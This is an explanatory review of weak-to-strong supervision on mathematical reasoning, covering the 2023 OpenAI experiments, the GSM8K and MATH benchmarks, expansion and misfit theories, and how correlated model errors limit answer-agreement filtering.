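# Weak-to-strong supervision of mathematical reasoning with verifiable final answers

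## Background: weak supervisors, mathematics benchmarks and checkable answers

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable model, the strong student, on the outputs of a less capable one, the weak supervisor or teacher. The supervisor's answers, which the student trains on as if they were true, are called pseudolabels. Usually a large model teaches a small one. Researchers reversed this because they expect people will one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than people at the task. Having a small model teach a large one lets researchers study a version of that problem now.

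Most of the theory on weak-to-strong supervision concerns classification, where an output is one label from a short list. A solution to a mathematics problem is a long text, and a correct one can take many forms. But it ends in a short answer, usually a number or an expression, which a program can compare with another answer or with an answer key (the true final answers to a set of problems). It is an open question whether this checkable answer is enough for a student model to outperform its teacher.

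### The experiment of 2023

The standard set-up comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, began with a worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works while the raters can tell good from bad. They could not do so for, say, a million lines of intricate code from a superhuman assistant. The team therefore put a small model in the rater's place and ran three steps:

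1. Create the weak supervisor. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels, then had it label examples that it had not seen. For the text tasks they split each dataset in half, one half to train the supervisor and the other for it to label.
2. Train the strong student. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train a ceiling. They fine-tuned the larger model on true labels instead. The accuracy of this version is the strong ceiling, roughly what the large model can do when its lessons contain no errors.

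All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The first was yes-or-no classification, using 22 text datasets converted to that format, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to produce the best next move. The third was reward modelling, where the model had to predict which of several chatbot replies a human rater would prefer. Chess is the closest of the three to mathematics because the student has to generate an answer that is either right or wrong.

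To compare results across tasks the team defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

Suppose a weak supervisor solves 40% of the test problems, the ceiling model solves 70%, and the student trained on the supervisor's answers solves 55%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0, one that reached the ceiling would score 1, and one that fell to 34% would score −0.2. (The ratio becomes unstable when the teacher is already close to the ceiling.)

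Students outperformed their supervisors in virtually every setting, though by very different margins. On the text tasks, Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 trained on the labels of a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap. When the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, the median recovery was nearer 25%, and adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised it to nearly 80%. In chess, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered close to none of the gap, while pairs of similar size could recover more than 40%. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

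It is not obvious why a student should outperform its weaker teacher. With unlimited data, a student that fits its teacher's labels should reproduce the teacher's errors too and end with a PGR of zero. The paper explains informally that the large model already has the ability from pretraining and the weak labels only draw it out. Later theories try to make this precise, some through correctly labelled neighbours that outweigh the wrong labels (expansion), others through the student's failure to fit its teacher exactly (misfit).

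### GSM8K and MATH

GSM8K is the easier of two datasets that recur in the mathematical versions of the experiment. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and its solution is written in ordinary prose and ends in a number.

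The answer key is good but not perfect. Cobbe and colleagues had workers re-solve problems that other workers had written, and they repaired or discarded any problem on which the final answers disagreed. In a second round on a smaller subset, 1.7% of problems still produced disagreement. One of the three sample problems printed in their paper has a wrong answer. Tina buys 36 sodas for six people; three of them drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the total and finds 11 left over instead of 14. *KisMATH* (2025), a study of the structure of models' reasoning, compared 1,000 test problems with the responses of OpenAI's o3 model and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, put the error rate higher, at 5%.

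MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced its 12,500 problems, which come from American high-school competitions and cover seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. Of these, 7,500 are for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, with 1 for the problems people find easiest in that subject. Experimenters later used these levels to supply answers only for the easy problems and test on the hard ones.

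An answer in MATH may be a fraction, a polynomial or some other expression, so checking it is harder than comparing two integers. Each solution puts its final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the answer, standardizes the notation and checks for an exact match with the answer key. It treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that these rules cover nearly all equivalent forms, but the program will still mark a few correct answers wrong.

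"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) reported that language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on its benchmark. On a sample of 20 test problems, a computer science doctoral student who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Extrapolating from the models available then, the paper estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, and concluded that the field would need new algorithms.

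Many papers test on only 500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, a subset known as MATH-500. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* when they moved the other 4,500 into the training set to get more training problems. They chose the 500 uniformly at random, and their histograms show much the same spread of subjects and difficulty levels as in the full test set.

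Frontier models now have little room left to improve on either benchmark. Zhang (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, measured GPT-5 at 97.4% on GSM8K. Vendrow and colleagues report that the best scores on MATH had already passed 90% by early 2025. Developers have started to leave such tests out. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5, recent flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, has a reported MATH-500 score. The remaining errors on GSM8K are hard to interpret, because an answer key with a few per cent of faulty items would lower a perfect solver's score by about as much as the best models now fall short. Faulty keys don't explain every failure, since Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up fifteen old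 benchmarks and still found frontier models failing simple tasks. A weak-to-strong experiment on GSM8K or MATH needs a student with room to improve, so it has to use models well behind the frontier.

### How a model learns to answer, and how it picks one

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each successive word or word fragment in a set of example solutions, which the weak supervisor writes in a weak-to-strong experiment. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged and places a few worked examples in the prompt. Burns and colleagues also tried in-context learning with weak labels, and for their largest students it matched or beat plain fine-tuning on such labels.

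A chain of thought is the written reasoning that comes before the final answer. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter model fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. The benefit of writing out the reasoning depends on the model and the problems. On MATH in the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse when the models wrote out a solution first.

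Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word at each step, so a model produces one solution per problem. Sampling picks among the probable words at random, so it can give a different solution each time. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Identifying the correct solution requires an answer key, so pass@k measures what a model can solve within k attempts rather than the accuracy a user would get. Majority voting returns the most common final answer among the samples and needs no answer key.

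Training can raise single-answer accuracy while lowering pass@k. When Cobbe and colleagues continued training on the same problems, single-answer accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems solved within 100 guesses fell sharply. The model was becoming overconfident, and its samples covered fewer of the possible solutions.

### Three meanings of "verifiable"

A mathematics problem may be called verifiable only because the experimenter scores the final test with an answer key. The student trains on weak answers alone, and the experimenter uses the key only afterwards, to measure the student's performance. The 2023 experiment was similar, although its supervisor had itself learned from true labels. Keeping the key out of the student's training requires care. On the text tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when true test accuracy peaked raised PGR by 15 percentage points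 over training to the end, and by 10 over stopping based only on the weak labels. They called stopping by true accuracy cheating and did not count it as a method. They also acknowledge that they checked results against the truth many times while developing their methods, so they held back GPT-4 and about half of the text datasets.

The answer key can also be used in training. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a separate model, a verifier, to predict the mark. Lightman and colleagues had a model write solutions to the training problems and fine-tuned on those that reached the correct answer. Weak-to-strong experiments can likewise use the key to discard a weak model's wrong solutions or mark them as wrong. The student then learns from both the weak model and the key, which is always right about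 final answers, so much of any gain over the weak model may come from the key.

Answers can also be checkable in the sense that two of them can be compared for equality without a key. Majority voting depends on this, as does any rule that keeps a training problem only if two models reach the same answer. GSM8K's creators vetted their key in the same way, by having people solve the problems again. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that wrong answers tend to differ, and sometimes they match. Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty benchmark questions by inspecting every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They treat their count as a lower bound, because this method misses a faulty question when all the models give the listed answer. Majority voting fails in a similar way on hard problems. With 100 samples per problem, Lightman and colleagues found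 that the most common answer was correct for 80.0% of a set of Advanced Placement calculus questions but only 32.8% of a set from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two of the competitions that supplied problems for MATH.

These distinctions matter because a supervisor of a more capable system may have no answer key. Burns and colleagues state that tasks humans cannot evaluate will have no true labels, and that they used such labels in their experiments for scientific convenience. Lightman and colleagues note that most MATH problems have answers that are easy to check, but expect this to stop being true in more complex domains. According to a forum post, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), the value of the approach lies in areas that lack accurately labelled data, and the alignment of an AI system's values is a clear case. An experiment that used a key in training is therefore weak evidence about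 the situation that prompted the research. An experiment that only compared answers is better evidence, but it still requires results short enough to compare, which a supervisor reviewing a million lines of code would also lack.

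## What the classification theories assume

A theory of weak-to-strong gains has to explain why the student's answers differ from its teacher's labels, and why they differ mostly where the labels are wrong. The expansion theory and the misfit theory, both from 2024, are attempts to explain this for tasks where each example has one correct output. A 2026 paper adds an account of what pre-training contributes.

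### Good labels, bad labels and neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a classifier that picks from a fixed list of labels, and a teacher that may decline to label some examples. The examples the teacher labels form the covered set. Within each true class, this set splits into a good part, where the teacher's label is correct, and a bad part, where it is wrong. The weak error rate, α, is the share of the class in the bad part.

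The running example is classifying the sentiment of film reviews. A crude teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. It wrongly labels a review positive if the review calls a film an incredible waste of money, so that review falls in the bad part.

The rule mislabels the same review every time, so the usual theory of noisy labels, in which chance corrupts a true label, doesn't apply. Lang and colleagues want to explain two effects that still occur in practice. In pseudolabel correction, the student is right on examples that the teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it is right on examples that the teacher left unlabelled.

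Neither effect is automatic, because both depend on the student. A student that only counts words can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then matches every label it was given, including the wrong ones, and has no basis for classifying the remaining reviews. A student built on a pretrained sentence representation does better with the same labels. The theory therefore needs assumptions about the student as well as the data, which it states using three definitions.

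- **Neighbourhood.** Every example has a set of neighbours, and the relation is mutual. The theorems allow any choice of neighbours. For text, Lang and colleagues suggest fluent paraphrases.
- **Robustness.** A student is robust at an example if it gives the same label to that example and to all its neighbours.
- **Expansion.** Take a set of good examples on which the student is both right and robust, and suppose it makes up a share p of the good part. Expansion with constant c means that the neighbours of this set make up more than c × p of the bad part. Sets below some minimum share q are exempt, and so are sets that no student of the given type could produce.

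Informally, the expansion condition requires bad examples to have many good neighbours. The formal version used for correction requires large sets of good examples to have a large part of the bad examples as neighbours. Being neighbours is mutual, so both versions concern the same links, but they use different denominators and can give quite different numbers.

### The correction bound, by counting

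Suppose the covered set contains 1,000 truly positive reviews. The teacher labels 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, so α is 0.1. After training, the student disagrees with the teacher on 60 of the 1,000 and is non-robust at 20. The expansion constant is 0.6.

Let k be the number of wrong labels that the student corrects. Each correction is a disagreement with the teacher, which leaves at most 60 − k disagreements on the good part, and every disagreement there is a mistake. The student also gets the 100 − k uncorrected reviews wrong. Its errors therefore number at most

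(60 − k) + (100 − k) = 160 − 2k.

If k could be zero, the guarantee would be 160 errors, which is worse than the teacher's 100. Expansion rules this out. On the good part, the student is right and robust on at least 900 − (60 − k) − 20 = 820 + k reviews. By expansion, the neighbours of those reviews include at least 0.6 × (820 + k)/900 of the 100 bad ones. The student must be right on these neighbours too, since robustness gives them the same label as a review it has right, and their true class is the same. So

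k ≥ 60 × (820 + k)/900,

which gives k ≥ 58.6. The student makes at most 42.9 errors per thousand, or 4.3%, against the teacher's 10%. This is the tighter of two correction bounds in the paper, worked out for one case. With the other numbers fixed, expansion has to exceed about 0.32 before the guarantee beats the teacher.

The paper's headline theorem gives up some of this tightness for a simpler formula:

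student error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × non-robust share

With the same numbers the terms are 0.06, 0.01 and 0.005, so the student's error is at most 0.075. The bound holds under two conditions. The size cut-off q must be below 0.75 × (1 − 2α), which is 0.6 here. The share of examples on which the student either disagrees with the teacher or is non-robust must be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4, which is 0.27 here. In the example, that share is at most 0.08. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, restate the bound in the same form and apply it to GSM8K and MATH. They interpret it to mean that discarding a weak model's doubtful answers lowers α but also shrinks the covered set.

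In this formula, more disagreement with the teacher's labels raises the bound on the student's error, but expansion makes some disagreement unavoidable. In the ideal case, with c equal to 1 and a perfectly robust student, the tighter bound becomes (disagreement − α)/(1 − 2α). A student that disagreed with exactly 10% of the labels in the example would then make no errors. Lang and colleagues show that this case reproduces a 1998 result on co-training, in which the teacher sees one half of each example, the student sees the other half, and the two halves are independent once the true class is fixed. The student can't copy the teacher's mistakes in this setting because its half contains no information about where they are.

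It is a strong assumption that a neural network gives an example the same label as every one of its neighbours. Lang and colleagues therefore also prove their bounds for a student that gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbours, so every example can have a few neighbours on which the student's answer changes. These bounds require expansion to still hold after a small fraction of the links between neighbours is removed. Earlier expansion results for self-training required the model to give most examples the same label as all of their neighbours.

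### Unlabelled examples, and why the teacher must be right more than half the time

For coverage expansion the counting starts from the unlabelled examples. Suppose a robust student is wrong on a share u of them. Being wrong there forces it to be wrong on their neighbours in the covered set as well. Where such a neighbour has a correct label, the student disagrees with the teacher. On the remaining share, 1 − u, the student is right, and there it disagrees with the teacher at every neighbour that has a wrong label. If the unlabelled examples expand equally well, with constant c, to the good part and the bad part, then

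disagreement ≥ c × [(1 − α)u + α(1 − u)]

and rearranging gives

u ≤ (disagreement − cα) / [c(1 − 2α)].

If α is still 0.1, c is still 0.6, and the student disagrees with 10% of the labels, then u is at most 0.083. If q is also no larger than 0.083, allowing for 2% of non-robust examples raises the bound on the student's error to about 0.106 on examples for which it never saw a label.

Requiring unlabelled examples to have wrongly labelled neighbours makes the bound tighter, because the disagreement that a correct student would show anyway can then be subtracted. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that needs only correctly labelled neighbours. With the same numbers, its upper bound on the error is about 0.205, roughly twice as large.

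The inequality also shows why α must be below one half. On unlabelled examples, each wrong answer adds disagreement in proportion to 1 − α, and each right answer adds it in proportion to α. Training favours the student with the least disagreement. When α is 0.1, a wrong answer adds nine times as much disagreement as a right one. When α is 0.5, both add the same amount, so the total gives no information about u. Above 0.5, the student can fit the labels better by being wrong. The correction formula also fails at 0.5, because its factor 2α/(1 − 2α) grows without limit as α approaches that value, and no value of q can satisfy the condition on q.

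This reasoning covers the worst case because Lang and colleagues assume nothing about which wrong labels the teacher gives, so they have to allow for a student that matches all of them. With two labels that is unavoidable, because each example has only one wrong label. They also require α to be below one half in every true class. A teacher that is right on 80% of examples overall can still fail this condition in one class.

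### The test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. Their teacher compared how often "incredible" and "horrible" occurred, and their student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They generated neighbours by paraphrasing reviews. A paraphrasing model that was prevented from using either word produced unlabelled neighbours, and GPT-4 wrote paraphrases that contained the correct word.

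Checking expansion over all possible sets is computationally intractable, so the team trained the student many times on different samples, measured expansion for the sets those students produced, and kept the lowest value.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error rate on labelled reviews | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, good to bad | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
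| Bound on student's error, labelled reviews | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error, labelled reviews | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Bound on student's error, unlabelled reviews | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's actual error, unlabelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.29 |

On negative reviews, the bound predicted correction, and the student cut the error rate from 11% to 4%. On positive reviews, the bound was above the teacher's error rate, and the student was slightly worse than its teacher. On unlabelled reviews, the student did much better than guessing in both classes. The theory therefore separated a case with correction from one without it, which most bounds of this kind do not do.

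The test is still small, with two classes, a two-word rule and a linear student, and Lang and colleagues call their experiments limited in scope. It also does little to test robustness, because setting the non-robust share to zero in their correction formula reproduces the reported bounds for labelled reviews.

The direction in which expansion was measured mattered. From bad to good, the constants were only 0.17 for negative reviews and 0.32 for positive ones. An earlier theorem on self-training, by Wei and colleagues, uses that direction and requires a constant of at least α/(1 − α), which is 0.49 for the positive reviews, so it does not apply to them. Even film reviews were a fairly poor fit for the intuitive picture of wrong examples surrounded by many correct ones, at least with paraphrases as neighbours.

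### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, do without neighbours. They consider regression, where the output is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the true value. The strong student keeps a fixed representation of the input, learned earlier, and training chooses a function on top of it from some class of functions. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak supervisor's. Their main theorem is

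student error ≤ weak error − misfit

so the student's gain is at least as large as its misfit.

A toy case with two inputs shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the true value is 3 for both, and the weak supervisor predicts 2 for one and 5 for the other. Its average squared error is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. If the two inputs look identical in the student's representation, the student must give both the same value, and the best fit to 2 and 5 is 3.5. The misfit between student and supervisor is then 1.5² = 2.25 and the student's error is 0.5² = 0.25, so the gain, 2.25, equals the misfit. The student cannot reproduce the difference between the supervisor's two errors, so it keeps only their average, which is 0.5 too high. If the supervisor had predicted 4 for both inputs, the student would have copied it exactly and gained nothing.

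Geometrically, training finds the point in the student's class closest to the supervisor. If the class is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it, the lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, as in Pythagoras' theorem, which gives the inequality.

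If the set of functions the student can learn is not convex, the student can do worse than its supervisor. For example, if the true value for a single input is 3, the supervisor predicts 4, and the student can predict only 3 or 4.5, the student picks 4.5 because it is closer to 4. Its squared error is then 2.25, while the supervisor's is 1. Training a linear layer on top of a frozen representation gives a convex set, but fine-tuning all the parameters of a language model, as most weak-to-strong experiments do, generally does not.

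The main theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the student's class contains the truth. If the supervisor's values for the two earlier inputs, 2 and 5, were correct, the student would still answer 3.5 and the misfit would still be 2.25, but all of it would be error the student introduced. The misfit is an attractive predictor of the gain because computing it requires only two sets of predictions, not an answer key. But we can't tell from the misfit alone whether the student failed to fit the supervisor's errors or failed to fit the truth.

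The misfit theorem is compatible with the expansion theory, in which disagreement with the supervisor counts against the student. The theorem's misfit is the disagreement that remains after the student has come as close to the supervisor as its model class allows. Any further disagreement, for example from poor training, doesn't help the student under either theory.

A second theorem in Charikar and colleagues drops the realizability assumption and lets the student train on a finite sample, but its bound has extra error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the squared-loss result to all Bregman divergences, a family of losses that share the Pythagorean property of squared distance. The extension covers classification, with cross-entropy as the error and Kullback–Leibler divergence as the misfit. Cross-entropy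 penalizes a model for giving low probability to the true label, and Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The result guarantees that cross-entropy falls, but not that accuracy rises, because a model can become better calibrated without changing the label it ranks first.

The convexity assumption has been harder to remove. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still lists Mulgund and Pabbaraju's bounds among those that depend on convexity, along with two sets of bounds from 2025 by Yao and others. Its own analysis drops the assumption and follows training step by step in a non-convex problem.

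### What pre-training contributes

Both theories assume that the student is already capable. Yao and colleagues ask where that capability comes from, using a model simple enough to analyse. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the true output depends only on how far the input extends along one hidden direction. The supervisor uses a direction that is somewhat wrong but better than chance. The student adjusts its own direction by gradient descent on the supervisor's outputs, using a number of examples proportional to d. Yao and colleagues choose an output function with no overall linear or quadratic trend, to represent tasks that are hard to learn from scratch.

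A randomly initialized student fails even if it trains on true labels. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the right one, and the gradient signal there is too weak to distinguish from noise. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that, as the dimension d grows, training leaves the student about as far from the truth as it began, so any supervisor that is better than chance outperforms the student.

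The classification theories model pre-training as finding the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If the inputs vary strongly enough in that direction and it is close enough to the hidden true direction, the student starts in a region around the truth where the average gradient pulls it towards the truth. At distance D, this pull is at least μD² − φD, where μ measures the curvature of the region and φ bounds the supervisor's bias. The pull is positive as long as D exceeds φ/μ, so the student approaches quickly at first and then stalls at a distance set by the supervisor's bias and the step size.

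This bound limits the student's distance from the truth but does not directly compare it with the supervisor's. To conclude that the student outperforms the supervisor, one must also assume that the supervisor's distance from the truth exceeds the bound. Unlike the constant-valued student in the toy case above, the student in this model can represent the supervisor exactly, so its advantage may not last. In the paper's simulations, a student that started with a correlation of 0.1 never beat the supervisor. Those that started at 0.7 or above soon did, but with prolonged training their error rose back towards the supervisor's level, so the gain depended on stopping early.

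In the same study, Yao and colleagues also tested language models. They took 154 checkpoints from the pre-training of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, both openly released, and trained each as a student on labels from a supervisor of about one billion parameters in the same family. The tasks were to predict which reply people would judge more helpful or more harmless. For roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student did not beat its supervisor. With later checkpoints, the student's performance improved, overtook the supervisor's and then levelled off with some fluctuation.

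Students also tended to perform better when a linear classifier could more easily identify the target concept from a checkpoint's internal representation. In the clearest case, for Pythia on harmlessness, this accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance. Part of that relationship probably comes from the experimental setup, because the students were also linear classifiers on frozen representations.

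The checkpoints are good evidence that the gain depends on what the student has already learned. They are weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that pre-training is "fundamentally necessary", since Yao and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work in which strong regularization or the student's architecture produces gains without it. Yao and colleagues tested no mathematical tasks and list mathematical reasoning as future work.

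### The assumptions to carry forward

Mathematical experiments can be held against five assumptions from these theories.

1. **A weak error rate below one half on the labelled set.** The expansion bounds require this in every true class, because otherwise a student may fit the labels better by being wrong.
2. **Correctly labelled neighbours.** Examples with wrong labels or none must be linked to enough examples with correct ones, under some definition of similarity that the experimenter can state.
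3. **A student that is robust across neighbours.** It has to give the same answer to most similar examples, or a correct answer on one does nothing for the next.
4. **A student that does not reproduce the supervisor's errors.** Its representation may be unable to express them, or training may stop before it fits them. In either case it must still be able to express the truth.
5. **An error measure defined on single labels.** Each theory scores one output per example, as right or wrong, by squared distance or by the probability given to the true label.

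## From class labels to final answers: what carries over and what does not

All correct solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same answer, so we can apply the classification theories by treating each solution's final answer as its class label. Solutions with the same answer then share a label, and a student agrees with its supervisor whenever their final answers match, even if their reasoning differs.

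*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives an example in which John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. One solution doubles 10 and adds 5. Another expresses John's total as 2x + 5 and substitutes 10 for x. Both have the label 25. The weak supervisor's solution leaves out the doubling and adds 5 to 10, so its label is 15.

Final answers differ from labels like "positive" and "negative" because each problem has many possible wrong answers, and an answer has meaning only within its own problem. Lang and colleagues required the teacher to be right more than half the time in every true class. For mathematics, this assumption makes sense only for the labelled set as a whole, because problems with the answer 25 may have nothing else in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, met the same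 difficulty with multiple-choice tests, where reordering the options changes which letter is correct.

### What agreement between two models is worth

Suppose a weak supervisor solves a share p of the problems and a strong student solves a share s. Their errors are independent, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of K possibilities. Both models are right on a share ps of the problems. Both are wrong on a share (1 − p)(1 − s), and in one out of K of those cases they give the same wrong answer. The probability that an agreed answer is right is therefore

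ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)/K]

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the GSM8K accuracies were roughly p = 0.25 for Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, and s = 0.56 for Llama2-70b, a much larger model from Meta. At these accuracies, both models are right on 14% of problems and both are wrong on 33%. If only one wrong answer is possible, as in a yes-or-no task, they agree every time both are wrong, and an agreed answer is right with probability 0.14/0.47, or about 0.30. With 17 possible wrong answers, they share a wrong answer on only 1.9% of problems, and the probability rises to about 0.88.

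Yang and colleagues kept only the training problems on which these two models agreed, and 87.97% of the agreed answers were correct. The match illustrates the mechanism but doesn't confirm the formula, because nobody measured the number 17. It is the whole number that brings the formula closest to 87.97%. The two accuracies also come from test problems, while the 87.97% comes from training problems.

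The formula is easier to interpret as odds. The odds that an agreed answer is right are

[p/(1 − p)] × [s/(1 − s)] × K

so agreement makes the student's answer more credible whenever K × p/(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means p > 1/(K + 1). With two labels the threshold is one half, as in the expansion theory. With 17 wrong answers it is one in 18, or 5.6%. A supervisor that is wrong on three problems out of four badly fails the error-rate assumption, yet only 12% of the labels that survive the comparison are wrong. The price is coverage, since the two models agree on just 16% of the problems.

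This improvement depends entirely on wrong answers being scattered. The expansion bounds cover the worst case, so having more possible labels does not relax their condition.

### When two models make the same mistake

The formula can be rewritten without assuming independence or equally likely errors. Let R be the share of problems that both models get right, W the share that both get wrong, and c the probability that their answers coincide when both are wrong. For any two models, the probability that an agreed answer is right is

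R / (R + cW)

In the example with 17 wrong answers, c was 1/17, or about 0.06. Several studies have measured c, or something close to it, and found much higher values.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance, and every pair exceeded the chance rate. On both leaderboards, models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as the developer.

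At c = 0.42, only half of the answers the pair in the example agrees on would be correct, compared with 56% for the student alone. Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models would agree on a wrong open answer, though, because they supply a few wrong options, often tempting ones, and models that would have made different mistakes can end up choosing the same letter.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often open-ended wrong answers match, but across repeated samples from one model rather than between two models. It drew eight solutions per problem and computed the probability that two of the wrong ones had the same answer. If five of the eight are wrong, with three ending in 12 and two in 15, then 8 of the 20 ordered pairs match and the probability is 0.4. For two sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen3, the average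 over MATH-500 problems ranged from 0.30 to 0.51, equivalent to choosing at random among two to three and a half wrong answers. If two separate models matched this often, the formula would give from 0.59 to 0.45 for the pair in the example.

Qwen3 has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the model's parameters. Switching it on raised the coincidence rate of the 32-billion-parameter version from 0.30 to 0.49. Part of the increase might have come from comparing different problems, because the model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and those that remain are on harder problems. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that each mode got wrong at least twice, and the increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough problems to analyse. These results are a more direct warning about treating one model's consistency as confidence than about agreement between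 two models.

Separate models can also make related errors, and *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The models may fail on the same problems because those problems are hard, or they may give the same wrong answer because they share a misconception. Liu measured the correlation between failures on the same problems. On MATH, it was 0.67 between repeated samples of one model and 0.47 between models from different families. On GSM8K, it was 0.70 and 0.48.

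Matching wrong answers harm an agreement filter, and a correlation of errors does not measure them. Failing on the same problems does no harm in itself. It raises R and W by the same amount, and in the example with 17 wrong answers, a rise of 5 percentage points in each increases the probability that an agreed answer is right from 0.88 to 0.89.

Liu also had four recent models from different developers answer each problem once. All four gave the same answer on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and that answer was right 99.5% of the time. In the paper's results table, unanimous wrong answers make up 0.4% of problems on MATH-500 and 1.4% on GSM8K, although the text reports none on the pooled mathematics sets. These rates are weak evidence that wrong answers tend to differ between models, because models this accurate are rarely all wrong on the same problem. The GSM8K figure is also close to the 1.1%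 of wrong entries that *KisMATH* found in the answer key, so some of the unanimous answers counted as wrong may have been right.

Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of c for actual weak-to-strong pairs. They used three supervisors for Llama2-70b. The estimates below assume that Llama2-70b solved 56% of problems in each case and that its errors were independent of the supervisor's.

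| Supervisor on GSM8K | Test accuracy | Agreed answers that were right | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.17% | 87.97% | 0.06 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.81% | 89.82% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.51% | 92.38% | 0.16 |

If the two models instead solved as many of the same problems as possible, the implied values would be 0.08, 0.09 and 0.12. Either way, they are far below the multiple-choice figures. They also rise with the supervisor's accuracy, which fits Kim and colleagues' findings, though three supervisors are too few to establish a trend.

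The comparison worked much less well on MATH. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, only 46.11% of the agreed answers were right, so more than half of the labels were still wrong after filtering and the error-rate assumption failed. When both models solve few problems, R is small relative to W, and even a modest coincidence rate leaves many shared mistakes among the agreed answers.

Goel and colleagues built a measure of model similarity from the same quantities. They compute how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were independent and evenly spread, which is the denominator of the original formula. Similarity is then

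(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the pair in the example, chance agreement is 0.16, so an observed agreement of 0.37 would give a similarity of 0.25. (The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, not only their top choices.)

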